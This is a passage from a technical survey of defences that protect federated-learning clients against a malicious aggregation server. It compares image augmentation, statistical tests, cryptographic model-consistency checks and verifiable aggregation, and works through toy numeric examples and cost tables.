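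Whether a copy meets this condition depends on what the neurons measure. Right-angle rotations don't change an image's average brightness, so they work well against attacks that bin images by brightness. Without protection, most reconstructions of images from batches of eight reached 130 to 145 decibels, which is essentially perfect. When clients added three rotated copies of each image, this fell to between 15 and 20 decibels, and the reconstructions were unrecognisable.

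Adding rotated copies of the images was enough to defend batches of 64 against trap weights, but with batches of eight the server still recovered many images perfectly, because some originals activated neurons that none of their copies did. Adding sheared (slanted) copies reduced the quality of the recovered images to below 25 decibels. Jeter and colleagues argue that training on altered copies teaches a model to respond to them as it does to the originals, but this argument gives little assurance about a layer whose weights the server has just replaced.

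The table shows the accuracy of ResNet18 with and without the defence. The ImageNet test used only ten classes.

| Copies added | ImageNet subset | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 75.2% |
| Rotated by right angles | 92.6% | 74.3% |
| Sheared | 95.4% | 73.7% |
| Rotated and sheared | 90.9% | 74.6% |

The combination needed against trap weights lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on the ImageNet subset and 0.6 on CIFAR-100. Clients also have to do more computation, because adding three rotated copies of each image makes the batch four times as large. The method applies only to images, and a table of ages and incomes has no obvious equivalent of a rotated copy. *OASIS* also does not prevent a canary gradient from revealing that a client has a certain photograph, because the original is still in the batch.

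### Statistical tests and cryptographic checks

The results of a statistical test apply to the attacks, networks and data it was tried on. Carletti and colleagues measured a perfect detection rate on four attacks, but a fifth could behave differently. Test results can also become outdated, because attackers can study a published test. The attack by Garov's group evaded the checks of 2023, but those of 2025 detected it.

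A cryptographic consistency check guarantees that the honest clients received the same model, but not that the model is harmless. As long as the keys are genuine and the cryptography is secure, this guarantee holds against every attack, including new ones.

The two kinds of check therefore stop different attacks. A consistency check stops gradient suppression, which a statistical test on the target's own device would miss because the target's model is normal. Clients need other protection, such as a statistical test or *OASIS*, against a manipulated model that every client receives.

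They also require different things from the client:

| Defence | What the client needs |
|---|---|
| Refusing to submit a zero gradient | Its own gradient, and other clients that run the same check |
| Test by Wang and Li | 128 of its own records and a suitable threshold |
| Checks by Carletti and colleagues | The agreed architecture, its own data, suitable thresholds and a trustworthy earlier model |
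| *OASIS* | Images, and time to train on several copies of each |
| Comparing signed hashes | The other clients' genuine public keys, and usually an extra round of messages |
| Masks that depend on the model | Secrets shared with other clients through genuine keys, and the same masking method on every client |

The statistical tests are easier for a hospital than for a phone, because a hospital always has a recent model for comparison and can run the tests on its own computers. The cryptographic checks need no earlier model and very little computation, but they work only if the other clients follow the same protocol.

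## Model checks without pairwise masks, and proofs that the sum is correct

Masks that depend on the model work because two clients who separately compute their shared mask get the same result only if they received the same model. Several newer protocols have abandoned pairwise masks, partly because dropouts make them inefficient. These protocols don't require any two clients to agree on something that depends on the model, so they need a separate consistency check.

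### Why the newer protocols have no built-in check

Sultan, Bo and colleagues (2025), in *RLSA-PFL*, have each client make its masks alone. The client sends its update to the main server and to each of several intermediate servers, and masks every copy differently. It adds each mask to one copy and subtracts it from another. Suppose A holds 4, there are two intermediate servers, and A picks the masks 31, 58 and 12. Modulo 100, it sends

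$$4 + 31 - 58 = 77, \qquad 4 + 58 - 12 = 50, \qquad 4 + 12 - 31 = 85$$

The three copies add up to 12, three times A's input. Each intermediate server adds up the copies it received from all clients, and the main server combines these totals with its own and divides by three. If A had calculated its masks from the model, they would still have cancelled, because A uses the same model for all three copies.

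*Armadillo*, which Ma and colleagues published in 2025, uses encryption instead of masks. Client $i$ picks its own key $s_i$ and sends

$$y_i = M s_i + e_i + \Delta x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the update, $M$ is a public matrix that all clients in the round share, $e_i$ is a small random error, and $\Delta$ is a factor large enough to keep the update distinguishable from the error. The sum of the keys decrypts the sum of these messages. In a toy version with single numbers, let $M = 7$ and $\Delta = 100$.

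| Client | Input | Key | Error | Sends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 1 | 422 |
| B | 7 | 5 | −1 | 734 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 | 215 |

The messages add up to 1,371 and the keys to 10. The server subtracts $7 \cdot 10$ to get 1,301, rounds to the nearest hundred, and divides by 100 to get 13. This works whatever model each client trained. If the server had sent B and C a disabled model, they would have sent 34 and 15, and the same subtraction would have left 401, which reveals A's 4.

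### Authentication codes sent through other servers

The check by Sultan's group relies on the intermediate servers. After each round, the main server sends the new model $\theta$ directly to the clients. It also picks a random key $s$ and computes

$$R = H(\theta) + s, \qquad S = \mathrm{MAC}_s(\theta)$$

where $H$ is a hash function and MAC stands for message authentication code, a short tag computed from a message and a key. It signs $R$ and $S$ and sends them to the intermediate servers, which check the signature and forward both values to the clients. Each client subtracts the hash of its own model from $R$ to get the key, computes the code itself and compares it with $S$. It also compares the codes that came through the different intermediate servers. If anything doesn't match, it stops taking part.

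An honest intermediate server forwards the same two values to every client. If A has the normal model and B and C have the disabled one, those values match at most one of the two models, so at least one client detects a mismatch. The scheme needs at least one honest intermediate server, because if all of them colluded with the main server, they could send each client values that match its own model. It also needs at least two honest clients, because with only one, the server could subtract everyone else's updates from the sum and recover that client's update.

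An authentication code normally protects against outsiders who don't know the key. In this scheme the main server chooses the key, so the code must also make it infeasible to find two models that fit the same $R$ and $S$. Codes built from a cryptographic hash function can do this.

The client whose model fits the code notices nothing. If that client is the target, it stays in the round while the other honest clients leave. The intermediate servers then protect it by stopping the round if the number of participants falls below a minimum. Colluding clients count towards that minimum, so the minimum has to be well above the number of colluding clients.

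As written, the protocol also leaves some models unchecked. The codes cover the model produced by a round, and the intermediate servers forward them only to clients who took part in that round. Clients therefore get no code for the initial model, and a new client gets none for the first model it receives, although Sultan and colleagues advertise that clients can join at any time. *Buffalo* has the same gap for first-time participants.

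Clients receive the lists of participants along with the codes and check that the lists agree. This lets them detect whether the main server told different intermediate servers to add up different groups of clients. But they see the lists only after the main server has the totals, which is too late to prevent the attack.

Sultan and colleagues measured computation time with ten intermediate servers and updates of 50,000 entries. Checking the model took a client about 3.8 milliseconds. A client's total computation per round took about 49 milliseconds in the version for malicious servers, compared with 8 in the version for honest-but-curious ones. With 1,000 clients, an intermediate server needed about 2.5 seconds, compared with 0.05.

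The uploads are a bigger burden. At 64 bits per entry, one copy of the update takes 400 kilobytes, and a client sends 11 copies, or 4.4 megabytes. The masking scheme requires this data, and the check adds only a few short values per intermediate server.

Whether the trust assumption is reasonable depends on who runs the intermediate servers. Sultan and colleagues suggest large cloud companies, which they consider more trustworthy than other users' devices. Ma and colleagues object to multi-server designs in general. They argue that an organisation running all the servers itself can rarely isolate them from one another convincingly, and that using external servers adds engineering work and operational risk. They also point out that industry has consistently used a single server.

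### A majority vote among the decryptors

In *Armadillo*, a single server relies on decryptors, as in *Flamingo*. Each client splits its key into shares and sends one to each decryptor. Each decryptor adds up the shares it receives and returns only the total to the server, which uses these totals to reconstruct the sum of the keys. The decryptors therefore decide whose updates the server can read.

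Ma and colleagues suggest having the decryptors enforce a common model. Each client hashes the model it received and sends the hash to the decryptors, who take a majority vote and leave out the shares of every client in the minority. In a group of 1,000 under gradient suppression, 999 clients report the hash of the disabled model and A reports a different one. The decryptors leave out A's key, so the server can decrypt only a sum of zeros, and A's update stays private even though the majority received the manipulated model.

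A client that uses the wrong hash is only excluded here, whereas with model-dependent masks a single such client ruins the sum for everyone. This suits *Armadillo*, which mainly aims to let an honest server finish the round whatever malicious clients do. The main tests assume that at most 5% of clients are corrupt, so colluding clients could change the outcome of the vote only if the honest ones were almost evenly split.

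Ma and colleagues do not report the vote's overhead, but it should be small. A client could send the hash with its encrypted update, so the vote would need no extra round of messages. The client would have to sign the hash because the message passes through the server. A 32-byte hash with a 64-byte signature adds little to the 166 to 660 kilobytes that a client already uploads. A decryptor already receives 224 bytes per client, so for 1,000 clients the hashes and signatures would increase its download from 224 to 320 kilobytes.

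The larger problem is that the proposal is only a few sentences in the paper's discussion, not part of the protocol. The protocol's privacy theorem assumes an honest-but-curious server, which would never send clients different models. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge another attack by a malicious server. The protocol lets a decryptor prove that a client sent it an invalid share, and the server could provoke such a complaint about an honest client, exposing that client's share. The vote would therefore stop gradient suppression but would not make *Armadillo* safe against a malicious server.

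This second weakness is hard to remove because *Armadillo* also makes clients prove that their updates are within an allowed size. Many proofs of privacy against a malicious server use a thought experiment in which a hash function's output is replaced after the fact. That step fails if the clients have already committed to the output to prove that their updates are valid. According to Ma and colleagues, two earlier protocols, RoFL and ACORN-detect, are claimed to offer both protections but lack a formal proof. They add that the obstacle applies to this style of proof and doesn't show that such a protocol is impossible.

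### Comparing models that nobody can see

Sun, Sadia and Roy Chowdhury (2026), in *NOMAI*, want to hide the model from the clients as well, because companies may regard it as a trade secret. A client therefore can't hash the model or train it. Instead, it splits its data into secret shares and distributes them to a small committee of clients. The server gives the same committee shares of the model. The members compute the gradient from both sets of shares without seeing the data or the model. Public randomness determines who sits on each committee. The server learns only the sum of the committees' gradients.

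A dishonest server could give one committee the normal model and all the others a disabled one. The total would then be that committee's gradient. In a test with a million clients and a small model for MNIST digits, each committee handled about 58 clients, so the attack would reduce the number of clients whose gradients are mixed together from a million to about 58.

To prevent this, the committees compare their copies before they compute anything. Let $w_k$ be committee $k$'s copy of one weight and $c$ the number of committees. The committees pass their shares to a main committee, which computes

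$$D = \sum_{k=2}^{c} r_k\,(w_k - w_1)$$

where each $r_k$ is a public random number. This involves only subtraction, addition and multiplication by known numbers, which the members can do on their shares. If all copies are equal, $D$ is zero. To find out whether it is, each member publishes an encoded form of its share, and combining these gives $g^D$ for a public value $g$. The result is 1 only if $D$ is zero. Any other result stops the round.

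Suppose three committees hold the copies 20, 20 and 23, and all arithmetic is modulo 101. The second and third copies differ from the first by 0 and 3, so $D = 3r_3$. If $r_3 = 40$, then $D$ is 120, which reduces to 19. Since this is not zero, the committees detect the mismatch. Because 101 is prime, $3r_3$ is zero only if $r_3$ is zero, so they miss the mismatch one time in 101.

The random factors matter when differences could cancel each other. With the copies 20, 23 and 17, the differences are 3 and $-3$, which add up to zero. The test instead computes $3(r_2 - r_3)$, which is zero only if the two random numbers are equal, again a chance of one in 101. More deviating copies don't change this chance, because for any values of the other random numbers, exactly one value of the last one makes the total zero. The committees must draw these numbers after the server has handed out its copies,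 since a server that knew them could choose differences that make the total zero.

*NOMAI* calculates modulo $2^{61} - 1$, a prime of about 2.3 quintillion. A server that tried to cheat in each of 10,000 rounds would have about a one in 230 trillion chance of ever passing the test. A second test, with a similarly small chance of failing, confirms that the shares each committee passed on belong together.

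These odds hold only if no committee contains too many corrupt members. In the test with a million clients and the MNIST model, each committee had 57 members, and up to 14 could be corrupt. Sun and colleagues chose these numbers so that, if 1% of all clients are corrupt, the probability that any committee exceeds its limit is at most one in a trillion. A server that can register Sybil clients could push the share of corrupt clients above 1%.

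In the version for honest-but-curious participants, with 100,000 clients, raising the corruption rate from 1% to 25% increased the committee size from 43 to 341 members and the computing time per member from 0.28 to 11.7 seconds.

Only the version for malicious participants includes the comparison of models. Sun and colleagues did not time this step separately, but they timed each version as a whole. The table gives the computing time per machine, in milliseconds, for one training iteration on MNIST digits.

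| Clients | Honest-but-curious | Malicious | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 210 | 239 | 29 |
| 10,000 | 255 | 387 | 132 |
| 100,000 | 283 | 462 | 179 |
| 1,000,000 | 341 | 693 | 352 |

The difference also includes checking that each client's gradient is valid. It grows with the number of clients because there are more committees to compare. The times exclude network delays and come from a 12-core server processor, so a phone would probably need longer. With 100,000 clients and a 100-millisecond delay for each exchange of messages, an iteration took 5.8 seconds in the malicious version.

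The MNIST model has only about 500 parameters. For a model with 1.07 million parameters and a million clients, an iteration took 5.2 seconds of computation and 472 megabytes of traffic per machine. Hiding the training from everybody accounts for much of this, so *NOMAI* is inefficient for a project that needs only a consistency check.

The comparison covers only the weights, but the server also sets the rule for which gradients are valid and may enter the total. The formal guarantee requires all committees to have the same weights but allows each committee a different rule. A system that relies on this check should compare the rules too, just as clients who hash the model should include the training settings in the hash.

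Hiding the model also prevents clients from running the tests by Wang and Li or by Carletti's group, which examine the model's parameters or its behaviour on local data. If the server gives every committee the same manipulated model, the comparison passes and no client can check the model for signs of tampering.

However, some of those manipulations might not work in *NOMAI* as published. Binning and trap weights need neurons that are completely inactive on most records, but *NOMAI* replaces ReLU with a polynomial, whose slope is zero only at isolated points. Sun and colleagues did not test any attack, so this remains a conjecture.

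### Proving that the server added correctly

A consistency check applies to the model that clients receive at the start of a round. The server could still announce a false sum of their updates at the end, and a client can't recalculate the sum because it knows only its own update. Verifiable aggregation makes the server prove that the sum is correct.

Two early designs, VerifyNet and VeriFL, date from around 2020. In VerifyNet, the server sends each client a proof along with the result. In VeriFL, the amount of data needed for verification doesn't grow with the length of the update. Both use homomorphic hashes, for which $H(x + y) = H(x) \cdot H(y)$. *Buffalo* later used the same kind of hash.

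A toy hash with this property is $H(x) = 2^x$ modulo 101. The inputs 4, 7 and 2 have the hashes 16, 27 and 4, whose product is 1,728, or 11 modulo 101. The server announces the sum 13, and the clients accept it because $2^{13}$ is also 11 modulo 101. If the server announced 14, the hash would be 22 and the clients would reject it. The toy version reveals the inputs, because anyone can look up which number has the hash 16, and it has far too few possible values. Real schemes use large groups and hash whole vectors, and they can hide the individual hashes in commitments until the server has fixed its answer.

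Proposals from 2025 use homomorphic authenticators, tags that the server can add up but not forge. In the simplest version, the clients share a secret number $\alpha$, and client $i$ attaches the tag

$$t_i = \alpha x_i + p_i$$

where $p_i$ is a fresh random number that the other clients can also compute but the server can't. The tags add up to $\alpha \sum_i x_i + \sum_i p_i$, which the clients can check against the announced total. To change the total by 1, the server would have to change the sum of the tags by $\alpha$, which it doesn't know. This is cheaper than hashing with large exponents, but in this simple form a single colluding client can tell the server $\alpha$ and make the tags worthless. *SealAgg* (2026) and *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (September 2026) also belong to this line of work.

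None of this stops gradient suppression by itself. When the server silences B and C, the inputs are 4, 0 and 0, and the server announces the correct sum, 4. The hashes are 16, 1 and 1, and their product, 16, equals $H(4)$. The tags also match, so the sum passes both checks even though it reveals A's update.

Proofs about the clients' inputs have the same limitation. *Armadillo* makes each client prove that its update doesn't exceed a maximum size, and *NOMAI* tests gradients in a similar way. These checks keep malicious clients from distorting the model, but a zero update passes them.

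A proof of the sum can help if clients also use it to decide which model they train next. Suppose a fixed group of hospitals starts from the same model, and each hospital applies the proven totals to its own copy. The server then never sends a model, so it can't send a disabled one. The hospitals must also check that they all received the same total over the same participants. Otherwise the server could give two of them correct totals for different groups, and their models would diverge.

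Phones that join for a single round can't follow the model's history this way. They have to accept a starting model from the server, and a proof that an earlier sum was correct does little to help them check that model unless they can also link the sum to it.

### Which manipulations each check covers

The table lists what published work supports for each check. A dash means the check isn't designed for that manipulation or no paper shows that it works. "Different models" means that clients receive different models in the same round, and "one bad model" means that every client receives the same manipulated model. The table includes the main defences from earlier sections for comparison.

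| Check | Different models | One bad model | Chosen or fake participants | False sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masks that depend on the model | Yes, with genuine keys | – | – | – |
| Codes through intermediate servers | Yes, after a client's first round and with one honest intermediate server | – | Detects conflicting participant lists, but not fakes | – |
| Majority vote on hashes | Proposed, without a proof | – | – | – |
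| Random combination of differences | Yes, if every committee stays within its limit of corrupt members | – | – | – |
| Proof of the sum | – | – | – | Yes |
| Verifiable random selection | – | – | Limits the server's choice, but fakes only up to an assumed share | – |
| Per-element secure aggregation | – | Proposed, but not tested against attacks | – | – |
| Statistical tests by Carletti and colleagues | – | Detected the four attacks tested | – | – |
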